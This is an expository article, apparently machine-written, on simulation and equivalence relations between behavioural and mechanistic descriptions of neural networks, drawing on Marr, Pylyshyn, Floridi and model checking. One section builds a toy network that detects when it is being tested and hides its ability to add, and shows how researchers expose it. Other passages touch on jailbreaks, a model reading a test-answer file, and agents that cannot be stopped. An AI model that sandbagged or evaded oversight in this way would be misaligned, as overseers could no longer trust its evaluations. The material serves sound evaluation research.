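# Simulation relations between behavioural and mechanistic descriptions of neural networks

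## Two descriptions of one network, and why matching outputs is not enough

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output using a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure has adjusted on examples. Researchers describe such a program in two ways. A behavioural description covers only inputs and outputs, including any text the network writes. A mechanistic description also covers which internal variables carry which information and how they produce the output. Both descriptions can be true of the same network. Computer scientists use simulation relations to say exactly how the two are related. A simulation relation pairs states of two systems so that, from any paired states, the second system can match every step of the first with a step that leads to paired states again.

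Testers produce the behavioural description by running the network on many inputs. Interpretability researchers produce the mechanistic one by recording and changing what happens inside the network between input and output.

### What a network computes on one input

A language model first cuts the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. These numbers pass through a series of layers made up of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and, in most designs, applies a simple non-linear function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation on that input. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, some layers also move information between token positions.

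The last layer produces one number, a logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary. The program turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. If there were two candidate tokens, with logits 2 and 0, the more likely one would have a probability of about 0.88. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again for the next one. The weights stay the same throughout, while the activations change with the input.

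A behavioural description covers a model's input and output tokens, and perhaps the logits behind the output tokens. Any reasoning the model writes out before it answers also consists of output tokens, so it belongs to the behavioural description even where it reads like a report of what happened inside the model.

A mechanistic description needs the activations, but a list of them is not enough. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) argue that understanding a system such as the brain requires describing its parts, their organisation and their activities, and showing how these produce the behaviour of interest. They want the description to be abstract, which a file of ten billion activations is not, and detailed enough to run, which rules out a statement such as "the model has learned arithmetic".

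### Two networks that add three bits

Two small networks, A and B, each take three bits, a, b and c, and output how many of them are 1. Each network has a single hidden unit, h. In network A, a and b feed the hidden unit, which computes h = a + b, while c runs directly to the output unit, which computes h + c. In network B, b and c feed the hidden unit, which computes h = b + c, while a runs directly to the output unit, which computes a + h. Every connection has a weight of 1.

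| a | b | c | h in A | h in B | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The outputs agree in all eight rows. The hidden units disagree in four of them, wherever a and c differ.

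*On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) defines two networks f and f′ as strictly equivalent if f(x) = f′(x) for every input x, and A and B meet this definition. The paper also allows looser standards, because two classifiers may always choose the same top class but rank the remaining classes differently. Some looser standards are not transitive. If "equivalent" means that outputs lie within 0.1 of each other, network P can be equivalent to Q, and Q to R, while the outputs of P and R differ by 0.2.

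Testing usually leaves doubt about untried inputs, but the table for A and B covers every possible input. Even so, the output columns do not show whether a network ever forms the sum a + b, or even whether it adds, because a list of eight stored answers would have the same output column. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026), a preprint on AI systems as extensions of a person's mind, uses a lookup table of this kind to argue that functional equivalence takes more than matching outputs, and it treats a system that memorises without generalising as a mere record. Testing a memoriser on inputs it has not stored exposes it, but the list of eight answers already covers every three-bit input.

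Infinitely many other networks also give the same outputs as A. Raising both weights into A's hidden unit to 5 and lowering the weight on its outgoing connection to 1/5 changes the hidden unit's values to 0, 5 and 10 but leaves the output unchanged. Any other non-zero number would work in place of 5. This variant could arguably count as the same mechanism on a different scale, but B hardly could. The same is possible in larger networks. *No Substitute for Functionalism* (2020), a paper in a debate about theories of consciousness, discusses recurrent networks, which feed their hidden activations back in at the next time step. Another recurrent network with different weights among the hidden units can give the same outputs from different hidden states.

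An observer can also mistake a regularity in the material a mechanism handles for a fact about the mechanism itself. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, in *What is Cognitive Science?*, imagines a box that emits single and double electrical spikes. The double spike comes before the single one, except after one longer pattern, where the order is reversed. A program that reproduces this would be easy to write. But the box is transmitting English words in Morse code, and the regularity is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". A single spike is the letter e, a double spike is i, and the longer pattern is c. If the box transmitted German, the regularity would disappear with no change to the wiring. Pylyshyn concludes that an observer can learn almost nothing about how the box works from the pattern of outputs.

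### When somebody damages, edits or retrains a part

The difference between A and B doesn't matter to a user as long as both networks are left intact. But suppose the hidden unit in each network fails and its activation stays at 0. Network A then outputs c, and network B outputs a. On the input 1, 0, 0, the damaged A gives 0, while the damaged B still gives the correct answer, 1.

An edit can go wrong for the same reason. An engineer who wants a network to stop counting c, and who believes it works like A, will set the weight on the direct connection to zero. If the network works like B, the direct connection carries a, so the edit leaves b + c instead of the a + b she intended.

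The difference is less obvious with retraining, and no test of outputs could reveal it beforehand. Practitioners often adapt a trained network to a new task by adjusting only its last layer. New last-layer weights p and q can produce any function of the form p(a + b) + qc in A, and any function of the form pa + q(b + c) in B. Suppose the new task is to count a and b but ignore c. Network A can do this with p = 1 and q = 0. Network B cannot, because it would need q = 1 to count b and q = 0 to ignore c.

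Damage can therefore serve as evidence. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) argue that a good fit to human behaviour is not enough to make a large pretrained model an explanation of human thinking. Once a model fits, they propose that researchers disrupt particular components and check whether the behaviour changes as the theory predicts. For network A, the theory "a and b first" predicts that a dead hidden unit leaves an output of exactly c. Researchers can make the test systematic by setting h to chosen values instead of waiting for it to fail.

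### Marr's three levels

Cognitive scientists faced this problem well before interpretability researchers did, because they had plenty of human behaviour to study but little access to what produced it. David Marr, who worked on vision, proposed analysing an information-processing system at three levels. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) applies the scheme to artificial networks and explains it with a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, the register performs addition. At the algorithmic (or representational) level, it might use decimal, binary or Roman numerals, and with decimals it would add the least significant digits first and carry. At the implementation level, it might be a mechanical device or a silicon chip.

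A and B are the same at Marr's computational level but differ at the algorithmic level, because they do the additions in a different order. The variant of A with weights of 5 and 1/5 is harder to classify. It follows the same steps as A, but its hidden unit represents the partial sum on a different scale, and the algorithmic level covers representation as well as procedure. Newell, Pylyshyn and Anderson each divided the levels in their own way, and Varma (2014) lists their parallel schemes in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*.

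He et al. ask every study to state the level of its main claim. The claim that a model can complete sentences grammatically is computational. The claim that it first locates the subject, then works out whether the subject is singular or plural, and then chooses the matching verb is algorithmic. The claim that certain neurons encode the number of the subject is about implementation. In their longer example, deception, the computational questions are what counts as lying for an AI system and which inputs and internal states decide whether it lies. The algorithmic question is how the model represents the true state of the world and an intention to deceive, and how it combines the two. At the implementation level, researchers look for the circuits that do this. Finding no lies in testing gives evidence on only part of the computational question.

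### Weak and strong equivalence

Two systems are weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs. According to *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, a chapter of the textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?*, strong equivalence also requires that they use the same algorithm and the same architecture, meaning the same built-in basic operations. These usual names come from Pylyshyn's 1984 book, though both words appear earlier in the title of *Strong, Weak, and Functional Equivalence in Machine Simulation*, by Rosenberg and Mackintosh (1974). The chapter illustrates how little weak equivalence can mean with ELIZA, a 1960s program that fitted users' sentences into templates and sent back replies. Some users were very hard to convince that it was not human.

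Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, defines strong equivalence more exactly. Procedures P and Q are strongly equivalent if they are weakly equivalent and there is a function f that maps every intermediate state of P to exactly one state of Q, such that whenever P goes from state S to state T, Q goes from f(S) to f(T). A and B do not meet this definition. After the hidden unit has computed its value, A holds the pair (h, c) and B holds the pair (h, a). On the input 1, 0, 0, A holds (1, 0) and B holds (0, 1). On the input 0, 1, 0, both hold (1, 0). So f would have to map A's state (1, 0) to two different states of B, which no function can do.

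Not everyone thinks the stronger notion is worth pursuing. Buller reports an argument by the philosopher Flanagan about a computer that outputs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 126 for the inputs 1 to 6. The formula (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n fits these outputs and also predicts 727 and 2528 for the next two inputs. The programmer then reveals that the last term is really + (2n − n). Flanagan would accept both formulas as explanations, since both predict everything the computer does. Buller objects that they are hypotheses about which states the computer passes through, so they contradict each other. Flanagan's tolerance is harmless for someone who only wants to predict an intact machine. It fails in the case of the dead hidden unit, where two accounts that had predicted the same outputs predict different ones.

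When outputs can't distinguish between two models, we need other evidence, and Pylyshyn's main proposal was relative complexity. This means comparing how a model ranks problems by the number of basic steps each needs with how the same problems rank by the time people take. The textbook example is Sternberg's work on memory in the 1960s. People saw a list of one to six digits, then a single digit, and had to decide whether it had been on the list. Suppose checking one item takes a constant time t. Someone who always goes through the whole list needs nt for a list of n items, whether the answer is yes or no. Someone who stops at a match needs nt for a "no" but on average only (n + 1)t/2 for a "yes", so their reaction time should rise half as steeply with list length for "yes" as for "no". Sternberg found equal slopes, which supports the exhaustive search, although stopping early would have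 been more efficient.

Such evidence has limits. *Cognitive Architectures*, the next chapter of the same textbook, points out that psychologists can infer different processes from the same results, such as Sternberg's straight lines. Buller adds that how long a computation takes is a property of the physical machine, not the algorithm, so reaction times can help choose between algorithms only if a given type of mental step always corresponds to the same type of brain process. He concludes that procedures and the brain must be studied together. Error patterns cannot settle the choice for him either, since errors are outputs and weakly equivalent algorithms would make the same ones. Buller also cites 1977 experiments by Nisbett and Wilson in which people asked how they reached an answer often failed to report what had influenced them, though later authors disputed how widely that result applies.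 Shah and colleagues similarly warn that a language model's written reasoning can omit the true source of a decision.

Timing could not distinguish A from B, because each performs two additions on every input. A researcher can read and change every activation in an artificial network, which Sternberg could not do with his subjects. Interpreting those activations is still difficult because, as Shah and colleagues note, layers and activation patterns do not map cleanly onto concepts such as working memory.

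Researchers still apply the old distinction to current models. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) equate weak equivalence with agreement at Marr's computational level, and Pylyshyn's strong equivalence with agreement at the algorithmic level. Their example is Centaur, a language model that Binz and colleagues trained further on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices on new tasks better than models designed for those tasks, but Richardson and colleagues consider it at most weakly equivalent to human cognition. They cite tests in which Centaur often kept fitting people's original choices after experimenters removed the task instructions or made them misleading. These tests still examine only outputs. They show that the match does not extend to inputs outside the original range, so it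 is reasonable to infer a difference in process, but they do not show that difference directly.

Richardson and colleagues also think Pylyshyn's standard is too strict when one system is a brain and the other a transformer. They rename it "hard" equivalence and reserve "strong" for a coarser match between features of the two processes, such as trial and revision. A state-by-state match is more realistic between two networks, or between a network and a simple model of it, but it may still be more than the purpose requires.

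### The order of work

How much of a network's inside has to match depends on the claim being made, so the researcher first states the claim, for instance that the network adds a and b before it brings in c. The claim determines the observables, the quantities the researcher must be able to read off, which here include the partial sum as well as the bits and the total. The researcher then specifies the relation that must hold between the network and the simpler account of it, such as equal totals or a state-by-state match like Buller's. To test the account, the researcher changes internal values, watches the output, and scores how often the account predicted the result. A trivial or rival account might have got the same score, so the researcher checks for this before using the result in an argument, for example that cutting the direct connection will remove c from the total and leave the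 rest unchanged.

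## Choosing the observables for a given claim

Researchers can use a method from the philosophy of information to work out which observables a claim calls for. *The Method of Levels of Abstraction* (Floridi, 2008) presents it as a series of definitions, each building on the one before. Luciano Floridi developed the method with the computer scientist Jeff Sanders, and their joint report, *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004), already contains the same definitions and several of the examples.

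### From a variable to a level of abstraction

A typed variable is a name together with its type, the set of values it may take. For example, the variable "colour" could have the type {red, amber, green}. A typed variable becomes an observable once somebody states which feature of the system it represents, such as the colour a traffic light is showing. An observable is discrete if its type has finitely many values, and analogue otherwise.

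What a variable represents matters as much as its type. Floridi imagines two people who each record a variable h whose values are rational numbers. Peter uses h for a person's height in feet and Ann uses it for height in metres, so they have the same typed variable but different observables. Similarly, the hidden units of networks A and B share the name h and the values 0, 1 and 2 but represent different sums.

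An observable's type limits what a record can hold. Three values are enough for a traffic light in Rome, but Oxford needs a fourth because red and amber light up together for part of the cycle. An engineer building the light needs a measure of wavelength instead. A marking scheme for language models that has only "right" and "wrong" also needs another value, for when the model declines to answer.

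A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. The system may never produce some combinations of their values. For example, at a junction with four traffic lights, the types permit four greens at once, but a working junction never shows them. Floridi therefore adds a predicate, a condition that is true of exactly the combinations the system can produce. He calls this predicate the system's behaviour at that level, and a level together with its behaviour a moderated level. "Behaviour" in this sense can include internal variables. For network A, with output y, the behaviour is "h = a + b and y = h + c". The types allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 96 combinations of a, b, c, h and y, and the predicate is true of eight.

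With too few observables, a system that follows strict rules can look random. Floridi's example is "files-chess", which is chess as it appears to someone who sees each piece's file (the column running from one player to the other) but not its rank (the row across the board). A rook that moves along its file seems to stay still, and a rook that moves sideways looks just like a bishop. When a piece moves to a file that holds an enemy piece, the enemy piece sometimes disappears and sometimes does not, and the observer cannot tell why without knowing the ranks.

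According to Floridi, an observer who sees only the files in a chess game can recover the original game by adding the matching view of the ranks. This is true only if she can tell identical pieces apart. White rooks on a1 and b2 give the same two views as white rooks on a2 and b1, because both positions have one rook on each of files a and b and one on each of ranks 1 and 2. Separate records of two observables do not show which values occurred together. A researcher who logs a network's outputs on one batch of inputs and its activations on another has the same problem, which she can avoid by recording both on the same run.

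### When two levels are consistent

Comparing a network with a simpler account of it requires two levels of abstraction. Floridi uses the term "gradient of abstractions" for a finite set of moderated levels together with relations that link their observables. In a nested gradient, each level refines the one above it, so every detailed observation corresponds to at most one abstract observation, and every abstract observation corresponds to at least one detailed observation.

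Floridi also requires the levels to be consistent. Let p be the behaviour at the abstract level and q the behaviour at the detailed level, and let R(x, z) hold when the abstract values x belong with the detailed values z. Translating p to the detailed level gives a new predicate:

P(p)(z) = there is an x such that R(x, z) and p(x)

The consistency condition is

q ⇒ P(p)

In words, everything the detailed system can do must correspond to something that the abstract description allows.

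For the traffic light, the abstract observable is the colour and the detailed one is the wavelength. R relates each colour to every wavelength in its band. Suppose the bands are 500 to 565 nanometres for green, 585 to 595 for amber and 620 to 750 for red. At the abstract level the light may be any of the three colours, which translates into "the wavelength lies in one of the three bands". The detailed behaviour of a working light is that same predicate, so the condition holds. If a faulty lamp emits light at 470 nanometres, no colour corresponds to that wavelength, and the condition fails.

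The condition requires the abstract description to allow everything the real system can do, but the description may also allow more. Computer scientists call such a description an over-approximation. Suppose the abstract level also listed blue, with a band around 470 nanometres, and the lamp worked properly and never showed blue. The detailed behaviour would still imply the translated one. An abstract level that ruled out nothing would satisfy the condition for any system whose states all had a counterpart in it.

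Floridi calls the consistency conditions "in general quite weak", but later in the same article calls the condition "a remarkably strong one". Both can be right, because the condition's strength depends on how much the abstract behaviour rules out. He compares consistent levels to the interlocking answers of a crossword, which reduce the number of possible solutions but do not guarantee that the solver has found the setter's. He takes this conformity between levels from computer science, where engineers establish it by simulation, and turns it into a definition.

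### Objections to the method

The computer scientist Jan van Leeuwen objected in 2014 that a level of abstraction needs annotations, outside its formal definition, to specify what perspective to take towards it. Floridi could reply that every observable already comes with a statement of what it represents.

A third small network, G, shows that this reply is not enough. In G, the bits a, b and c run directly to the output unit, which adds them. A hidden unit also computes h = a + b, but its outgoing connection has a weight of zero. The observables have the same types as in A and represent the same features, and the same predicate is true of the same eight combinations. But setting h to 0 changes A's output whenever a or b is 1, while it never changes G's. Van Leeuwen is therefore right that the definitions leave something out, but here the researcher can supply it without an annotation by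 adding another observable, the output after she sets h to a chosen value.

Van Leeuwen also gave an example from the analysis of abstract machines in which the number of levels is unbounded. This matters less when comparing one network with one simpler account, because that comparison requires only two levels.

Gobbo and Benini (2012) argue in *The Minimal Levels of Abstraction in the History of Modern Computing* that a bare relation between sets gives no way back from the abstract level to the concrete details, which a programmer needs when she debugs. They prefer category theory, a branch of mathematics in which each map includes its starting domain. But Floridi's gradient lists the levels on both sides of each relation, so anyone who has the whole gradient can look up the band for red. Their objection applies better to a study that reports that a network "computes the partial sum" without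 stating which activations the researchers read.

The definitions also don't determine which level to choose. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, a critique of how Floridi and Sanders apply the method, argues that there are no natural levels. The choice can reverse a verdict. In *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test*, Floridi considers a learning program whose user sees only how it interacts with its surroundings. At that level the program appears to change its own rules, and he counts it as an agent. A user who can read the code sees that the program follows fixed rules, and at that level he no longer counts it as adaptive. A researcher who picks the level after seeing the results could therefore pick the verdict, so the claim has to specify the level beforehand.

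### A menu of observables

Floridi uses Turing's imitation game to show how to set out the options for observables. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to say which is which. The coarsest level has a single observable, of type {right, wrong}. Another level records which identification the interrogator made, and a more detailed one records the whole sequence of questions, addressees and responses.

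| Observable | What it takes to measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Top answer | One run per input, without access to the inside | How close the other answers came |
| Full output distribution | A probability for every token, which a provider may withhold | How the network arrived at the probabilities |
| Action sequence | A working environment, a log and often long runs | Why the system took each step |
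| Written reasoning | Little to record, but much to read and interpret | Influences on the answer that the text omits |
| Internal activations | Access to the running network, and a lot of storage | Whether later layers use the information |
| Outputs under intervention | The same access, and a new run for every change to every input's computation | The effects of changes nobody tried |

Outputs are easy to collect, and *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) notes that output tests also help compare models with different internal architectures. But the top answer alone can be too coarse. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 and "no" 0.49 has the same top answer as one that gives "yes" 0.99. If a program samples a hundred answers from each, the first model will produce about 49 noes and the second about one. Floridi makes a similar point about a coin. A single toss, with the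 type {head, tail}, cannot show whether the coin is fair, so the observables have to be the number of tosses and the list of results.

Action sequences matter for models that use tools, for example to open files or run commands. A log may show that a model opened a file containing the test answers, but not whether it used them. The model's written reasoning may not settle this either, because it can omit the file's influence.

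A model with 80 layers and 8,000 activations per layer at each token position has 640,000 activations per token, or 640 million for a text of 1,000 tokens. Researchers therefore often study a simpler substitute for the network, but the substitute also leaves things out. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) examines such work by the AI company Anthropic. The substitute models do not cover attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between token positions. They put what they fail to capture into large "error nodes", and they have difficulty representing inactive or inhibitory circuits.

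Even a perfect record of activations would support only a limited conclusion. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses a model that refuses some requests. If the activations at a layer predict whether the model will refuse, refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer does not necessarily compute refusal, because earlier layers might encode some other concept that affects both these activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may conclude that this intervention works under the conditions she tested, but not that she has found the refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse.

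Joshi and colleagues also note that interventions take many experiments and that people have to label the outputs. For network A, setting h to each of its three values on all eight inputs takes 24 runs. A network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs of components, so switching off each pair on 100 prompts would take about 50 million runs.

### "The model answers correctly"

This claim is only about outputs, so its level of description needs the question, the model's answer and a mark. Agreement means the mark is "right" for every question in a stated set. A, B and G all pass on the eight possible inputs, and the differences between their hidden units are irrelevant to this claim.

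Most questions have several acceptable answers, so requiring the model's answer to be identical to a reference answer would be too strict. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) uses inclusion instead. An output is sound if the set of propositions that a user reads from it lies inside the set that an ideally informed person could draw from reliable content. The empty set lies inside every set, so a model that asserts nothing is sound on every question. "Answers correctly" must therefore also require the model to give an answer, and the mark needs a third value for when it does not.

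If the program samples its answers, the claim must also include a rate, such as "correct at least 95 times in 100", and the observable becomes a list of marks from repeated runs. When the answer is a single token, the full distribution over tokens could replace the repeated runs. For longer answers, there are usually too many possible texts to add up their probabilities.

### "The network adds a and b first"

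Here the simpler account has an observable that is not in the outputs, the partial sum s = a + b. The researcher has to specify where in the network she will read s, and for network A she reads it from h. Suppose she does not know whether she is studying A, B or G.

If she requires only the outputs to agree, all three networks pass. If she also requires h to equal a + b on every input, B fails on four of the eight inputs, but G still passes. To rule out G, she also has to compare the outputs under intervention. According to the account, setting h to a value v should give the output v + c. A gives this output in all 24 runs. G still gives a + b + c, which matches the prediction only in the 8 runs where v equals a + b. B gives a + v, which matches only in the 12 runs where a equals c.

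The claim therefore requires agreement on the totals, on the partial sum, and on the totals after the researcher changes the partial sum. It does not require the internal values to be on the same scale. The variant of A whose hidden unit takes the values 0, 5 and 10 also passes, provided the researcher reads s as h/5 and sets h to five times the value of s she wants to test.

### "The model does not conceal a capability"

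A wrong answer in a test may mean that the model cannot do the task, or that it can but doesn't do it during tests. Suppose network T takes three bits to add, a, b and c, and a fourth bit, t, which is 1 during tests and 0 otherwise. A hidden unit g copies t, and the output unit computes a + b + c − 3g and replaces negative values with zero. T adds correctly outside tests, but during tests it outputs 0 for every input, just like a network Z that always outputs 0. Both score 1 out of 8, because 0 is the right total only for the input 0, 0, 0.

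To distinguish T from Z, the researcher has to compare the network's test score with its scores under other conditions. Disguising the tests, so that t is 0, would be enough if she knew how to do it. Otherwise she can leave t at 1 and set g to 0, after which T scores 8 out of 8. If a network conceals nothing, no such change should raise its score by much. The researcher does not need to know how the network adds in order to test the claim.

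She has to restrict which changes count. If she can set the output unit to a different value for each input, she can make Z give every correct total, but only by supplying the totals herself. Requiring the same setting for every input prevents this. Even then, fixing Z's output at 1 raises its score to 3 out of 8, because three of the inputs add up to 1. A higher score therefore counts as evidence only if it exceeds what a constant guess could reach.

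A gap between the two scores does not prove concealment either, because a model may do badly in a test when the questions have an unfamiliar format. The researcher therefore also needs an internal observable, which is what the unit that lowers the score represents. In T, g represents that a test is under way. If it represented the question format instead, she would have found a weakness but not concealment.

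When no change raises the score, the result depends on which changes the researcher tried. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look, weigh and feel the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. Similarly, a researcher who tried constant settings for the output unit but never changed g would find no difference between T and Z.

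## Choosing a relation: trace equivalence, simulation and bisimulation

After choosing the observables, a researcher has to decide how closely the two descriptions must agree on them. Trace equivalence compares only the sequences of steps that two systems can produce. Simulation requires one system to match the other step by step, and bisimulation requires the match to work in both directions. The choice determines which conclusions about a simple model also hold for the real system.

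### Transition systems

All of these relations apply to labelled transition systems. Such a system has a set of states, including a starting state, and a set of labelled transitions between them. The label is the part of a transition that an observer can see. For a language model, the state could be the text so far, and each transition would append a token and be labelled with that token. For an agent that uses tools, the labels could be the names of the tools it calls.

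A trace is the sequence of labels along a path from the starting state. Two systems are trace equivalent if they have the same set of traces.

A system T simulates a system S if there is a pairing of their states that includes the two starting states and meets this condition:

If s is paired with t, and s has a transition labelled x to s′, then t has a transition labelled x to some t′ that is paired with s′.

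In a bisimulation, the same pairing also meets the condition with S and T swapped.

Some authors label the states instead, and the labels are the observables under both conventions. Grumberg (2022), in *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking*, labels each state with the basic statements that are true in it, such as "process 1 is in its critical section", and requires paired states to have identical labels.

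The computer scientist Robin Milner introduced simulation to deal with a gap between what programmers think and what they write. *where simulation came from* (2025), a short history of the term, reproduces his handwritten memo of 1970. In one of Milner's examples, a programmer writes a theorem prover. Its clauses are naturally sets of formulae, but she may store them as strings to make the program faster. She still thinks in terms of sets, so she has in mind some mapping between her program and an ideal program "that never got written". Milner made that mapping explicit and showed that the real program is correct if the ideal one is. A similar relation holds between a network that stores a partial sum as an activation and a simple account of that network.

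In *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs*, Milner (1971) treats two programs as equivalent if each simulates the other. Grouping equivalent programs removes details such as how they store data, and Milner regards each group as an approximation to the algorithm its members share. To prove a simulation, one lists the pairs of related states and checks that each pair meets the simulation condition, without following any run from beginning to end.

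Park introduced bisimulation a decade later in *Concurrency and Automata on Infinite Sequences* (1981). His use of "simulates" can mislead a modern reader. When he writes that M simulates M′, M′ has to match the moves of M. In current usage, which Grumberg follows, the simulating system does the matching.

### Agents with the same logs

The standard example compares two systems, a.(b + c) and a.b + a.c, where a dot means "then" and a plus sign means "or". The letters stand for actions, not for the bits in networks A and B. Suppose a is starting a task, b is finishing it, and c is stopping at an operator's command.

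Agent U is a.(b + c). After it starts, it is in a state from which it can either finish or stop. Agent V is a.b + a.c. When it starts, it enters either a state from which it can only finish or a state from which it can only stop.

Both agents have the same traces (the empty trace, a, ab and ac), so they are trace equivalent. Their logs would look alike however long an operator kept them, because a log contains the actions an agent took but not the others it could have taken.

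U simulates V. The simulation relation pairs the starting states, both of V's middle states with U's only middle state, and the final states that follow the same action. From each pair, U can match any action V takes. V does not simulate U. When U starts, V has to enter one of its two middle states. If V enters the state that can only finish, it cannot match U's stop, and if it enters the other, it cannot match U's finish. The two agents are therefore not bisimilar.

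Two systems can simulate each other without being bisimilar. Agent W is a.(b + c) + a.b, which is U with an extra starting branch that leads to a state where W can only finish. W simulates U without using the extra branch. U simulates W because U's middle state can do everything that either of W's middle states can. But a bisimulation would have to pair W's "finish only" state with U's middle state, which can also stop, and W could not match that move.

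### Which properties carry over

A linear-time property is a condition on single runs, such as "the agent never stops before it has started", and a system has the property if every run meets the condition. Trace-equivalent systems share all the properties that a run can only violate at some definite point, such as "never sends". They may not share properties with "eventually". For example, if a is starting a task and b is finishing it, an agent that always finishes what it starts and an agent that sometimes halts after starting can both have the traces a and ab. A researcher has to compare complete runs to tell them apart.

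Branching-time properties also cover the options open at each state. Grumberg writes them with A for "on every path", E for "on some path", G for "at every point" and F for "at some point". The formula AG ¬(cs₁ ∧ cs₂) means that two processes are never in their critical sections at the same time. EF request means that a request is possible, and AG EF reset means that the system can get back to a reset state from any state it reaches.

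Properties that use only A are called universal, and properties that use only E are existential. If T simulates S, every universal property of T also holds for S, and every existential property of S also holds for T. Bisimilar systems share all properties of both kinds, as well as mixed ones such as AG EF reset.

| Relation | Properties that carry over | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Trace equivalence | Linear-time | Both ways |
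| T simulates S | Universal, which include linear-time | From T to S |
| T simulates S | Existential | From S to T |
| Bisimulation | Universal, existential and mixed | Both ways |

"Once it has started, the agent can always be stopped" is a mixed property, because it requires that every state after the start has some way to stop. It is true of U but false of V and W, even though U simulates both, so simulation does not preserve it. An engineer who proved it for a model like U and then deployed an agent like V could end up with an agent that would not stop. Simulation in both directions does not preserve the property either. Dams, Grumberg and Gerth point out in *Generation of Reduced Models for Checking Fragments of CTL* that two models have the same universal properties exactly when each simulates the other. U and W simulate each other, so they have the same universal properties, but only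 U can always be stopped.

Hennessy and Milner devised a small logic whose formulas are built from "true", "and", "not" and ⟨x⟩φ, where ⟨x⟩φ means that the system can do x and reach a state where φ holds. The formula ⟨a⟩(⟨b⟩true ∧ ⟨c⟩true) is true of U and W but false of V. The formula ⟨a⟩¬⟨c⟩true, which means that the agent can start and reach a state from which it cannot stop, is true of W but false of U. Hennessy and Milner proved that if each state has only finitely many transitions, two systems are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same formulas. So if two such systems are not bisimilar, some formula describes a difference between them.

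### Proving a property on a smaller model

Simulation became important in practice because real systems have too many states to check. In *Model Checking and Abstraction*, Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994) replace the values of each variable with a smaller set of abstract values, for example "even" and "odd" in place of all the integers. The abstract model has a transition between two abstract states whenever at least one real state represented by the first can move to a real state represented by the second. Every path of the real program therefore corresponds to a path of the abstract model, so a property that holds on all abstract paths also holds on all real ones.

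One of their examples is a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers. Checking it directly was impractical, so they kept only the remainders of one input and of the result after division by 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32. No two of these divisors have a common factor, and their product, 110,880, exceeds the 65,536 possible results, so the five remainders determine the result uniquely. The whole verification took just under 30 minutes on a workstation of the time.

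The specification also allowed the circuit to report an overflow instead of a result, so a circuit that always reported an overflow would have passed. Clarke and colleagues ruled this out with another abstraction, which kept only the approximate size of each number. Similarly, Grumberg points out that "every request is eventually granted" is true of a system in which no request can occur, so she recommends also checking that requests can occur.

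A property that fails in the abstract model may still hold for the real system. Suppose an agent can send a message only if a permission flag is set, and nothing ever sets the flag. If the abstract model leaves out the flag, it includes a path on which the agent sends a message, which the real agent never does. The usual remedy is refinement, which means putting some of the missing detail back, in this case the flag, and checking again.

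Clarke and colleagues also describe exact abstractions, for which a property holds in the abstract model if and only if it holds in the real system. These require all the real values behind an abstract value to behave alike in every operation of the program. In their experience, this requirement usually allows little simplification, so they work mainly with one-way results.

### Why the direction matters for safety

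Consider an agent with three actions: read, write and send. It starts in an idle state. Reading a file takes it to a loaded state, where it can write a summary or send the file. Both actions return it to idle. A researcher models the agent with the same two states but omits "send".

The agent simulates her model, since it can read and write whenever the model can. The model does not simulate the agent, because the agent can send in the loaded state and the model cannot. The property "never sends" holds for the model but not for the agent.

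This could not happen if the model simulated the agent. Suppose the agent had a run that ended in "send". The starting states are paired, so the model could match the agent's first step and reach a state paired with the agent's new state. It could then match each later step in the same way, which would give it a run that also ended in "send". So if the model simulates the agent and never sends, the agent never sends either.

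When only the agent simulates the model, the same argument shows that the agent can do everything the model can. The researcher can conclude that the agent can write after reading. If "send" occurred in the model, she could also conclude that the agent can send. Such a model can reveal dangerous behaviour, but the agent may also have dangerous behaviours that the model lacks.

Models built from logs usually have this weakness. If a researcher includes only transitions she has seen the agent take, the agent simulates her model by construction. The absence of "send" then means only that she did not see the agent send.

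For a safe conclusion she needs an over-approximation. Suppose an engineer removes the agent's ability to send but gives it a memory with thousands of states. A model with a single state, which can read and write at any time, simulates this agent. She can prove this by checking that every transition of the agent is labelled "read" or "write". The model is crude, since it can write before it has read anything, but it is enough to show that the agent never sends. Floridi's consistency condition runs in the same direction, although it compares single states rather than steps.

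The labels also have to distinguish the actions that matter. If the agent writes to a folder that automatically uploads its contents, and this is labelled "write", the proof succeeds even though the file leaves the organisation. Grumberg notes that, in general, a property checked on an abstract model can refer only to abstract values.

### Models that sample their output

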